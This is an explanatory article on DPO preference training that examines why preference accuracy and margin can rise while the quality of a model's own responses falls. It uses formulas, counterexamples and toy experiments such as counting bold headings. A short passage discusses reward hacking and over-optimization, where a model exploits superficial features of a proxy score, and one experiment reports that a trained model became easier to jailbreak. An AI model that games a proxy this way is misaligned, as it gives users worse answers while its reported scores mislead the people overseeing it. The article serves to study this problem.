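# Preference accuracy and model quality: telling a poor training signal from real improvement

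## What preference accuracy, margin and model quality measure

Preference training comes late in the development of a language model, after developers have trained it on a huge body of text and usually on examples of good answers. They give the model pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better, and adjust the model towards that answer. During training, the software reports two numbers that usually rise. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model favours the answer marked as better, and the margin is the size of its preference.

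Preference accuracy and margin may rise because the model is learning to write better answers, but they would also rise if the preference labels were bad in some consistent way. Neither is calculated from anything the model has written. It therefore matters exactly what they measure, both for reading a training log and for judging whether a small experiment can tell a poor training signal from a good one.

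### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *DPO Trainer*, a manual page for Hugging Face's training software, gives an example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". Real pairs are longer and much less clear-cut. According to *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on post-training, the labels come from human raters or, in most recent datasets, from a strong language model. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most datasets either rely on a single rater or release only the majority verdict, so a near-even split among raters looks the same as a unanimous vote.

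To learn from labels like these, developers need some account of how raters produce them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves for rating sports teams. It gives every response a score, r, and makes the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

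The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

This assumption is stronger than it looks. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, it implies that they prefer A to C about 77.8% of the time (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025, *Preference learning made easy*). Real raters may not follow this pattern, and may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can fit.

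### Reward models and DPO

A reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Developers train it on preference pairs so that its scores, when put into the Bradley-Terry formula, give the observed labels a high probability. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm pushes the language model towards higher scores. A penalty limits how far the language model's output distribution moves from that of the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The penalty is a constant, beta, times the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution has moved.

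Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal, the highest expected reward minus the KL penalty, and used the fact that this problem has an exact solution. The ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/beta), and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning that equation round gives the reward in terms of the model:

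$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the ideal model and π_ref the reference model. Computing Z is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible response. But Z depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so Z cancels. This leaves the first term of the reward, beta times the log of the probability ratio. When computed for the model in training, this term is the implicit reward.

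Putting the difference of two implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label, yields the DPO loss for one pair:

$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The subscripts c and r stand for chosen and rejected, π_θ is the model being trained, and r̂ is the implicit reward, with the log of the ratio written as a difference of two logs. The margin m is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset, and the model generates no text in the process.

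Each update pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, weighted by σ(−margin), so pairs that the model orders wrongly get the most weight. At the first update, the margin is zero for every pair, as *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) explains, so all pairs get the same weight, however large the gap in quality that the labeller saw.

DPO has fallen out of favor at the largest laboratories, but developers still use it. Lambert lists the open model Olmo 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2, all from late 2025, as models trained with DPO or a close variant. He thinks it can produce a solid model, but not the best one.

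### Four measures on fixed responses, one on new ones

Preference accuracy, often labelled "reward accuracy" in training logs, is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher implicit reward. Because the implicit reward is a ratio to the reference model, preference accuracy measures change from that model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as how often training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one.

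At the start of training, a model is identical to its reference model, so the ratio of their probabilities is 1 for every response, and the log of 1 is 0. The implicit reward is therefore zero for every response, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes, and every pair is a tie. Wills and colleagues give half credit for ties, so the untrained model scores exactly 0.5 regardless of how good it is. This rules out using preference accuracy to compare the quality of two different models.

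Not every tool gives ties half credit. Hugging Face defines the logged figure as the proportion of pairs in which the chosen response's implicit reward is "higher than" the rejected response's, so a model that ties on every pair scores 0. Accuracy can then jump to about 0.5 in the first few steps only because the rewards are no longer tied.

The logged margin is an average over pairs, so it can grow because the margins on a few easy pairs have become very large, while many other pairs are still ranked wrongly.

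Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response the higher raw probability, without reference to another model. Chen and colleagues consider it the more practical of the two accuracies because a deployed model draws its responses from its own probabilities and not from a ratio, though they do not recommend it as a measure of quality. Response length also affects it, because each extra token (a word or piece of a word) multiplies the response's probability by a number below one, and chosen responses tend to be longer.

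Reward-model accuracy is the share of comparisons in which a separate reward model scores the chosen response highest. Chance is 50% with two responses per prompt, but 25% in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), where most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones. A score of 60% would therefore be poor with two responses per prompt but respectable with four.

All of these measures use responses collected beforehand. Researchers call such data off-policy, where "policy" means the model in training. Computing the measures on held-out pairs, which the model never trained on, is good practice and guards against memorization, but those responses were also collected beforehand.

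Win rate, the on-policy measure, is how often a judge (a person or another model) prefers the response the trained model writes over one a rival model writes for the same prompt. Zhang and Ranganath argue for giving it priority. They require an evaluation to rise when the judge is more likely to prefer the response, and to weight each response by how often the model produces it. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that stretches the preference probabilities, meets both requirements. Accuracy on a fixed dataset fails the second because it can depend on responses the model would almost never write. The proof takes the judge's preferences as given, though, so a poor judge can still make the win rate misleading.

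### A worked example

Suppose beta is 0.1 and both responses in a pair have a log-probability of −100 under the reference model. A 100-token response has this log-probability if the model gives each token a probability of about 37%. Training then lowers the log-probability of the chosen response to −110 and that of the rejected response to −130.

The chosen response's implicit reward is 0.1 × (−110 + 100) = −1, and the rejected one's is 0.1 × (−130 + 100) = −3. The margin is −1 − (−3) = 2, which is above zero, so the pair counts as correct, and the loss falls from 0.693 (the log of 2, where every pair starts) to 0.127. The logged accuracy, margin and loss have all improved, but the chosen response is now e^10 (about 22,000) times less likely than before.

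The table sets this case beside two others, with the same beta.

| Case | Chosen, reference → trained | Rejected, reference → trained | Margin | Loss | Counts as correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 → −100 | −100 → −100 | 0 | 0.693 | tie |
| Both responses fall | −100 → −110 | −100 → −130 | 2 | 0.127 | yes |
| Chosen response rises | −100 → −90 | −100 → −110 | 2 | 0.127 | yes |
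| Reference favours the rejected response | −120 → −115 | −100 → −105 | 1 | 0.313 | yes |

When the chosen response's log-probability rises to −90 and the rejected one's falls to −110, the margin, loss and accuracy are the same as in the case where both fall. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so these three metrics can't be used to tell the two cases apart. The chosen response's own implicit reward can, since it is +1 when that response rises and −1 when it falls, and the software most people use already logs it. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, found that the sign of this reward was a better guide to which trained versions worked than accuracy or margin. Both responses can fall in real training, too. Hugging Face tells users that DPO typically works more by suppressing rejected responses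 than by promoting chosen ones.

It is hard to tell from the pair alone how bad it is that the chosen response became 22,000 times less likely. Spread over 100 tokens, the drop is from about 37% per token to about 33%, so the model's prose has not necessarily become much worse. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which could be better than the chosen one or could be gibberish. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that the loss does not directly control which responses gain probability.

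In the last row, the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one. Training narrows the gap to 10, so the pair counts as correct under preference accuracy. It counts as wrong under ranking accuracy because the trained model is still e^10 times more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. With this beta, the margin would have to pass 2 before the chosen response became the more likely one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) traces the problem to the loss, which can be low for a model that still gives the rejected response a higher probability whenever the reference model did too.

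Margins are multiplied by beta, so they can't be meaningfully compared between runs with different betas. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls from −100 to −110 and that of the rejected response falls from −100 to −130, the margin is 2 at a beta of 0.1 and 10 at a beta of 0.5, even though the final model is exactly the same.

### The question, stated precisely

Preference accuracy is the proportion of pairs in a dataset for which training has shifted the odds towards the response that the labeller chose. True quality, which is what matters to a user, is how good the trained model's own responses are on average, by whatever standard the training was meant to serve. Nobody can measure true quality exactly outside artificial experiments, so developers use a measurable proxy, such as agreement with labels or a reward model's score.

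Preference accuracy measures how well the model agrees with labels on responses written by others, while model quality is about the responses it writes itself. The question is when higher accuracy is evidence of higher quality.

Preference accuracy can rise while model quality falls if the labels are wrong. If "chosen" and "rejected" were swapped throughout a dataset, the DPO loss would keep the same form, and a model that learned the swapped labels would become more accurate on them while its preferences got worse. Real labeling errors are milder, and some are random, which is called label noise. Others follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as a rater's preference for long answers, which is called label bias. Bias makes a training log more misleading than noise does, because learning the bias raises accuracy on held-out pairs that share it.

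Even with perfect labels, preference accuracy would not fully measure model quality, because the responses being compared often come from other models. One recipe that Lambert describes, which was used for Olmo 3, takes the chosen response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, then trains a third model on the pair. Telling those two responses apart is a different skill from writing a good answer. Even if the pairs come from an earlier version of the model being trained, training moves the model away from them. In a run reported in *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving after the win rate had peaked and begun to decline.

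Goodhart's law, which grew out of economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on monetary policy, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies the law to preference training. Early on, a high proxy score goes with real quality, but later the model reaches kinds of output where the score depends mostly on superficial features. Over-optimization is training past the point where a rising proxy score still brings rising quality, and you can't locate that point from a log that shows only the proxy score.

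## What theory guarantees about preference accuracy

Preference accuracy usually rises as DPO training lowers the loss. A theorem supports this link, but it assumes more freedom than DPO has, and it does not cover the quality of what the model writes.

### From a lower loss to higher accuracy

Wills and colleagues treat DPO as an ordinary classification problem, where the task is to predict which of two responses to a prompt raters prefer. The margin of response A over response B is the prediction, and the sigmoid function converts it into an estimate of the share of raters who prefer A.

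Suppose 70% of raters prefer A. The average loss over their labels is lowest when the forecast is also 70%, which requires a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Any majority for A makes this ideal margin positive. A predictor with the lowest possible loss therefore picks the majority's choice on every pair, and no predictor can agree with more of the labels. In this sense, minimizing the loss maximizes preference accuracy.

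The maximum accuracy can be far below 100%. If raters split 70–30 on every pair, the best predictor agrees with 70% of the labels and has a loss of 0.611. A model that scored 80% on its training pairs would have memorized some of the raters' disagreements.

Real training never quite reaches the minimum, so it also matters how accuracy suffers on the way there. The bound is:

$$P^* - P \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{L - L^*}$$

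P is the model's preference accuracy and L is its average loss, while P* and L* are the best values any predictor could achieve. An excess loss (L − L*) of 0.005 guarantees that P is within 10 percentage points of P*. To guarantee that it is within 1 point, the excess loss has to fall to 0.00005.

The proof starts from the fact that, on any one pair, the excess loss equals the KL divergence between the real split among raters and the forecast split. By Pinsker's inequality, a small divergence means a small error in the forecast. A forecast sides with the minority only if its error is at least the distance between the real split and 50%. Small errors can therefore reduce accuracy only on pairs where raters were almost evenly divided, and the reduction on those pairs is small. Wills and colleagues' contribution is to apply this argument to DPO, and they don't present the mathematics as new.

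The bound is hard to apply to a training log because nobody knows L*. A loss of 0.62 is almost ideal if raters split 70–30 but poor if they nearly always agree. The bound also concerns the average over all pairs the data source could produce, while a developer has only a sample. A version for finite datasets adds several terms, including one for sampling error. With 10,000 pairs, implicit rewards limited to between −1 and 1, and 95% confidence, this term alone allows a shortfall of 34 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 21 million pairs. These are worst-case figures, and a real model may do far better, but the theorem guarantees little for a small experiment.

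The theorem also concerns agreement with labels, and it holds even when the labels are biased. Wills and colleagues explicitly say they don't treat preference accuracy as a complete measure of the quality of generated responses.

### Preferences that no score can express

So far the predictor could assign any margin to any pair. DPO doesn't have that freedom, because its margin is always the difference between two implicit rewards. Take three responses to one prompt and go round the triangle, and the rewards cancel:

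$$m(A,B) + m(B,C) + m(C,A) = 0$$

Raters' majority preferences, however, can form a cycle. If three raters rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The ideal margin for each pair is log 2, or about 0.69, so the three margins add up to 2.08 instead of zero. Any model that assigns each response a score must get at least one of the three pairs wrong. It can agree with at most 56% of the labels, while a predictor that treats each pair separately could reach 67%.

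Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. They also showed that with three or more raters, whose rankings are partly random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses to the same prompt grows. That result depends on how their model generates the rankings, and it doesn't establish how often cycles occur among real raters. A dataset with one pair per prompt can't reveal a cycle.

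The ideal margins can conflict even when raters' preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. The majority's order is A, B, C. The ideal margins are 0.41 for A over B and 4.60 for B over C, which together require a margin of 5.00 for A over C. But the ideal margin for A over C, based on the raters' preferences, is 0.41.

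If each pair appears equally often, the scores with the lowest loss rank B highest. They predict that 57% of raters prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A. These scores match 66% of the labels, whereas scores in the order A, B, C would match 73%. Minimizing the loss therefore reduces preference accuracy here, so the lowest loss no longer guarantees the highest accuracy. The bound still holds, because an excess loss of about 0.10 permits a shortfall of up to 44 points.

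*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example for RLHF, in which the response that beats every rival by majority vote does not get the highest reward. It also argues that if majority preferences form a cycle, randomness in training would probably give one response a slightly higher reward, and the model would then favor that response for no good reason.

A larger network can't remove this mismatch. Wills and colleagues measure it by taking the sum around each triangle, squaring it and averaging over triples of responses, and they call the result triangle-curl. As long as the scores are bounded and raters are never close to unanimous, the excess loss of a model of any size can't fall below a fixed fraction of the triangle-curl. The paper leaves estimating triangle-curl from data to future work, so for now a developer whose loss has stopped falling can't easily tell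 whether the model is too small or the preferences don't fit any score.

### Pairs that count as correct but stay in the wrong order

Even when scores fit the preferences perfectly, a pair can count as correct while the rejected response remains more likely than the chosen one. This happened in the earlier example, where the reference model favoured the rejected response. Chen and colleagues worked out exactly how low the loss on a pair must fall before the chosen response becomes more likely than the rejected one.

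Let c be the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response, meaning the log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one. The margin can then be written as

$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)} + c\right)$$

The trained model ranks the pair correctly when the log-ratio inside the brackets is zero or more, so the margin m must be at least βc. Since the loss is −log σ(m), this is equivalent to a loss of at most −log σ(βc). The thresholds for β = 0.1 are as follows.

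| c | Rejected response is likelier under the reference model by a factor of | Margin needed to flip the order | Loss needed to flip the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1 | 0.313 |
| 20 | 485 million | 2 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 5 | 0.007 |

In the worked example, c was 20 and training had brought the loss down to 0.313. The loss has to fall to 0.127 before the two responses are equally likely.

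Length alone can produce a c of 20. If each token has a probability of about 37%, a chosen response that is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one starts 20 behind in log-probability. Each DPO update also weakens as the margin grows. Its weight is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.27 at 1, 0.12 at 2 and less than 0.01 at 5, so pairs that need a large margin get very small updates as they approach it. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* describes this as a region where a model can get stuck, with the loss falling while the rejected response remains more probable than the chosen one.

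It is tempting to call every such pair a failure of training, but some of them are what the method prescribes. Chen and colleagues also derived the ideal model, the one that would result from perfect optimization on perfect data when raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

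With 70% support and a beta of 0.1, the last factor is about 4,800, far below the 485 million needed when c is 20. The KL penalty therefore makes the ideal model keep the wrong order. The model would correct the order only if at least 88% of raters preferred the chosen response.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* treats ranking responses in the wrong order as a deliberate trade-off in RLHF but a flaw in DPO. This distinction is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives the same ideal model for both methods. Any difference must come from how training approaches that model or from less-than-ideal data.

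Chen and colleagues used the formula to calculate an idealized ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that the ideal model would put in the right order. The calculation needed several votes per pair, so they chose a dataset with four. For four publicly available models, the median idealized accuracy over a range of betas was between 93% and 99%. The models' actual ranking accuracy was 40% to 42%. Adjusting for response length raised this to 53% or 54%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

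The idealized figures are probably too high. Where all four raters agreed, the calculation put support for the chosen response at about 99.9%. But if only 80% of all raters would prefer a response, four raters picked at random will still all choose it 41% of the time. With a beta of 0.1, 99.9% support is enough to close a log-probability gap of 69, while 80% support is enough to close a gap of only 14. A more cautious estimate of support would reduce the difference between the ideal and actual models, but probably wouldn't remove it. The same researchers also found that DPO seldom flipped a wrongly ordered pair in their training runs.

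Ranking accuracy is still a measure on fixed responses, though, so a model could rank many pairs wrongly and write well, or the reverse.

### How the loss can improve while the win rate falls

Zhang and Ranganath prove that a lower DPO loss does not imply a higher win rate for the model's own responses. One reason is that the loss covers only the responses in the dataset. He and colleagues show in a theorem that DPO's implicit objective sums over the two labelled responses in each pair, whereas RLHF's sums over every response the model might write.

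Their counterexample has one prompt and three possible responses. Raters prefer A to B, and strongly prefer either to C. The reference model writes only A and B, so the dataset contains only those two. A trained model can rank A above B by a wider margin than the reference model does, and so have a lower loss, but write C most of the time. Almost everything it writes is then worse than what the reference model writes.

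Real language models give every string some probability, but the reference model in this example gives C a probability of exactly zero. A large enough dataset drawn from a real model would eventually include C, so the example should also be worked through numerically with C included.

In this example, the reference model writes C one time in a thousand, and the dataset consists of pairs of different responses drawn from that model. Raters follow Bradley-Terry exactly, preferring A to B 90% of the time and B to C 99% of the time. Beta is 1. The table compares the model that has the lowest possible loss with one that mostly writes C.

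| Model | Writes A | Writes B | Writes C | Loss | Preference accuracy | Win rate over the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |
| Lowest-loss model | 93% | 7% | almost never | 0.324 | 90.0% | 63% |
| Model that mostly writes C | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.371 | 89.6% | 7% |

The two trained models are within half a point of each other on preference accuracy, but one has a win rate nine times the other's. The labels are correct, the preferences fit a score, and every response is in the data. But pairs that include C make up only 0.4% of the dataset, so getting all of them wrong barely changes the averages.

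The better model does have the lower loss, by 0.047. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO loss has a unique minimum when the sampling can produce every response and the reference model gives each one some probability. If raters also follow Bradley-Terry, that minimum is the ideal RLHF model. The counterexample would therefore disappear with unlimited data and perfect optimization. Without them, a model whose loss is only slightly above the minimum can still be disastrously bad.

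The key factor is how well the dataset covers the responses that the trained model ends up writing. In the example, the bad model writes C 900 times as often as the reference model that supplied the data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) explain that guarantees for standard DPO require data that covers every model training could produce, which no real dataset does. Variants that are deliberately pessimistic about responses with little evidence behind them need much less coverage. They can compete with any model that the data covers well, even if the data covers other models badly. Barla and colleagues prove such a guarantee for their own variant, but only for a simplified setting with finite lists of prompts and responses.

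### One label per pair

The proof of a unique minimum also assumes we know how raters split on each pair, but most datasets give only one label per pair. With one label, the best prediction is that 100% of raters agree with it. No finite margin can produce that prediction, so the loss on the pair keeps falling as the margin grows.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can adjust the probability of every response independently. Under these assumptions, the loss approaches its minimum for any model that drives the probability of the rejected responses towards zero and keeps some probability on the chosen ones. Nearly all the probability can then go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. Raising beta doesn't prevent this, because it only changes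 how fast training gets there. *C2-DPO* (2025) explains that the loss places only one constraint on each pair, which isn't enough to determine the pair's two probabilities.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that if labels follow Bradley-Terry, a model that minimizes the loss must give every response in the data a probability above zero, because each has some chance of being the preferred one. This doesn't contradict the result from Fisch and colleagues, who assume one label per pair rather than the whole distribution of labels. Real datasets are closer to their assumption. The guarantee is also weak, since a probability of one in a trillion would satisfy it.

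The more doubtful assumption is that a model can adjust each response independently. In a real network the same parameters affect every response, so training that makes one good answer more likely tends to make similar answers more likely too. Fisch and colleagues reply that a model with billions of parameters and far fewer preference pairs comes close enough to the assumption for the problem to be real, but the mathematics doesn't settle whether they are right.

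### Fresh data

Collecting new pairs from the model throughout training deals with coverage by keeping the data matched to what the model writes, but Zhang and Ranganath show that it doesn't fully align the loss with the win rate. The loss still rewards accurate forecasts of what raters prefer, which isn't the same as writing what they prefer.

In one of their examples, the starting model writes A, B and C with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%. Raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. One trained model has probabilities of 60%, 7% and 33%, and another has 56%, 43% and 1%. The first has a lower loss than the second (0.59 against 0.64) but also a lower win rate over the starting model (69% against just over 70%). The first has also moved slightly further from the starting model, so the KL penalty can't explain its lower win rate.

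This failure is much milder than writing C nine times out of ten. Both models easily beat the one they started from, so choosing by the loss would only mean picking the slightly worse of the two. Of the two counterexamples, only the one with poor coverage produces a trained model worse than the starting model.

### How far a counterexample goes

A single counterexample is enough to show that higher preference accuracy doesn't imply better writing, even when the labels are honest and the preferences fit a score. Refining the accuracy figure on the same pairs won't change that.

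But a counterexample doesn't show how often the inference fails. The proofs consider every model that could have a given loss, and training reaches very few of them. It starts at the reference model, takes small steps and normally stops long before the loss reaches its minimum. Whether those steps lead towards something like the model that mostly writes C depends on the network, the data, the learning rate and the number of steps, and none of these theorems gives the probability that they do. Finding out requires training models and measuring their quality by a standard that doesn't come from the preference pairs.

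## Toy experiments in which quality is defined exactly

An experimenter can get an exact standard by choosing a quality so simple that a short script can measure it without error. The quality may be of no use to anyone, but the experimenter can check exactly what the model learned from the preference labels.

### Counting bold headings

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) defined the quality of a response as the number of bold section headings in it. They used a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and ended every prompt with a request for bolded sections. Before further training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response.

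They had the same model write responses with an exact number of headings and checked the counts automatically. They then trained it with DPO on pairs of these responses. For comparison, they also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses. Afterwards they counted the headings in responses to prompts the model hadn't seen.

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
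|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings against 3 | 6.1 |

Measured by the number of headings, a response with three headings is worse than what the model already wrote, and training the model to imitate such responses lowered its count to 4.4. Training it to prefer the same responses to ones with two headings raised the count to 81.1. No response in the data had more than three headings, so the model can't have copied this number. It learned to use more headings from the difference between the responses, and went far beyond the number in either.

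The equal pairs rule out that DPO adds headings regardless of the labels, or that training on text with headings is enough to add them. The reversed pairs contain the same kinds of response as the 3-over-2 pairs, but with the labels swapped, and the count fell to 1.1, so the labels must determine the direction of the change.

Geng and colleagues don't report preference accuracy or margin for these runs. Both can rise even when the labels are swapped, so the logs of the 3-over-2 and 2-over-3 runs could look equally good, although one model ended up with 81.1 headings and the other with 1.1. Only the run on equal pairs would look different, because its labels don't depend on the number of headings and accuracy on new pairs should stay near 50%.

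The 81.1 is a success by the stated measure, but a reader would call it a failure. In the sample output that Geng and colleagues print, an answer about graph theory went from 5 headings to 89, with nearly every word in bold. The labels were correct, since three headings beat two under the definition. But someone who thought three headings was ideal would have labelled these pairs the same way, so the data fit both "three is best" and "more is always better". The model behaved as if more were always better.

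### From headings to general ability

In a second test, Geng and colleagues measured general ability instead of headings. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 3B Llama model from the heading test answer 50,000 prompts, then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers. They measured quality by the average score on eight standard benchmarks, which does not define it exactly.

The average score across the eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Swapping the labels, so that the model learned to prefer the weaker answers, lowered it to 63.2, and fine-tuning the model on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. These changes go in the same directions as those in the heading experiment, but the 0.4-point gain is tiny. Seven of the eight benchmarks improved, and a single test of instruction-following accounted for half of the net gain. Chance variation between runs could easily produce a gain of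 this size, though the 1.1-point gap between the two label orders is harder to explain that way.

The effect was much larger in a full-scale training run. Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through fine-tuning but not preference training. It averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. The chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which scores about the same (57.5), and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scores 45.8. The larger model's response always counted as better, and nobody judged individual responses. The trained model averaged 63.4. It averaged 63.0 when trained instead on the original Tülu 3 preference data, for which GPT-4o had judged responses from a pool that included much stronger models.

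The lead of 0.4 means little, because Geng and colleagues tried several settings and random seeds and kept the best run. Matching the expensive data is still striking. About a third of the 6.2-point improvement came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model is the judge.

The same run also made the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Its average score on three tests of jailbreak resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the responses labeled "better" came from the model that was worse in this respect. Geng and colleagues suggest that the trained model learned this difference along with the useful ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1.

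They then built 21 datasets, one from each pair of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o scored the quality of the responses on a five-point scale. Performance rose with the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55, after which larger gaps didn't help. Two datasets made the model worse than before training. Both used chosen responses from the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, and rejected responses from models with 32 or 14 billion, which were far better than the model being trained.

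### Does the chosen response have to be good?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started from the same Tülu model, but in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* they argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, which seems to contradict all this. When they kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the rejected ones, performance hardly changed. Better chosen responses consistently helped, even when the gap to the rejected ones stayed the same.

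Their theoretical argument rests on a formula for the model that minimizes the DPO loss, when chosen and rejected responses come independently from two pools:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here π_c and π_r are the probabilities of a response in the chosen and rejected pools, respectively. Pan and colleagues add that it would be unreasonable to expect a trained model to write much better responses than the chosen ones.

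The formula doesn't support that last claim. Suppose there are only two possible answers, one good and one bad. The good answer makes up 30% of the chosen pool and 20% of the rejected pool, and the model gives it half the time before training. The chosen-to-rejected ratio is 1.5 for the good answer and 0.875 for the bad one, so with a beta of 1, training raises the odds of the good answer from 1 to 1.71. The trained model gives the good answer 63% of the time, more than twice as often as it appears in the chosen pool. With a beta of 0.1, the model gives it 99.5% of the time. Geng and colleagues observed the same extrapolation.

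The formula does support Pan and colleagues when the rejected responses come from the model. With a beta of 1, π_r and π_ref then cancel, and the trained model reproduces the chosen pool. Pan and colleagues also prove that if the model in training continually regenerates the rejected responses, and beta is small, DPO behaves almost like fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Training should then make the model worse if the chosen responses are worse than its own. Geng and colleagues saw this happen when they trained the 8B model to prefer its sibling's weaker answers to its own.

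So weak chosen responses can help if the rejected ones are even weaker, but are likely to hurt if the rejected ones are better responses from the model itself. The studies still disagree about strong chosen responses. Geng and colleagues found that once the chosen responses were about as good as the model's own, improving them added little, whereas Pan and colleagues found that it kept helping.

Pan and colleagues also prove that training leaves a good response's probability unchanged if that response can't appear in the data. This can't hold for a real network, because all responses share the same parameters. Responses with 81 headings became typical even though the heading data contained none. In that case the shared parameters moved the model further in the direction of the labels, but they can also move it in the opposite direction.

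### When probability moves to the opposite answer

DPO can widen the margin while the chosen response becomes less likely, as the first worked example showed. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and investigate where the lost probability goes. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse responses.

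The simplest experiment used one prompt and single-token answers. The prompt gave a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The model was first fine-tuned briefly on the preferred answers, then trained with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. This was repeated with ten prompts.

Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" on average from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained included "No" and "Never". This shift in probability was benign when the two answers had opposite meanings. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were variants such as lowercase "yes".

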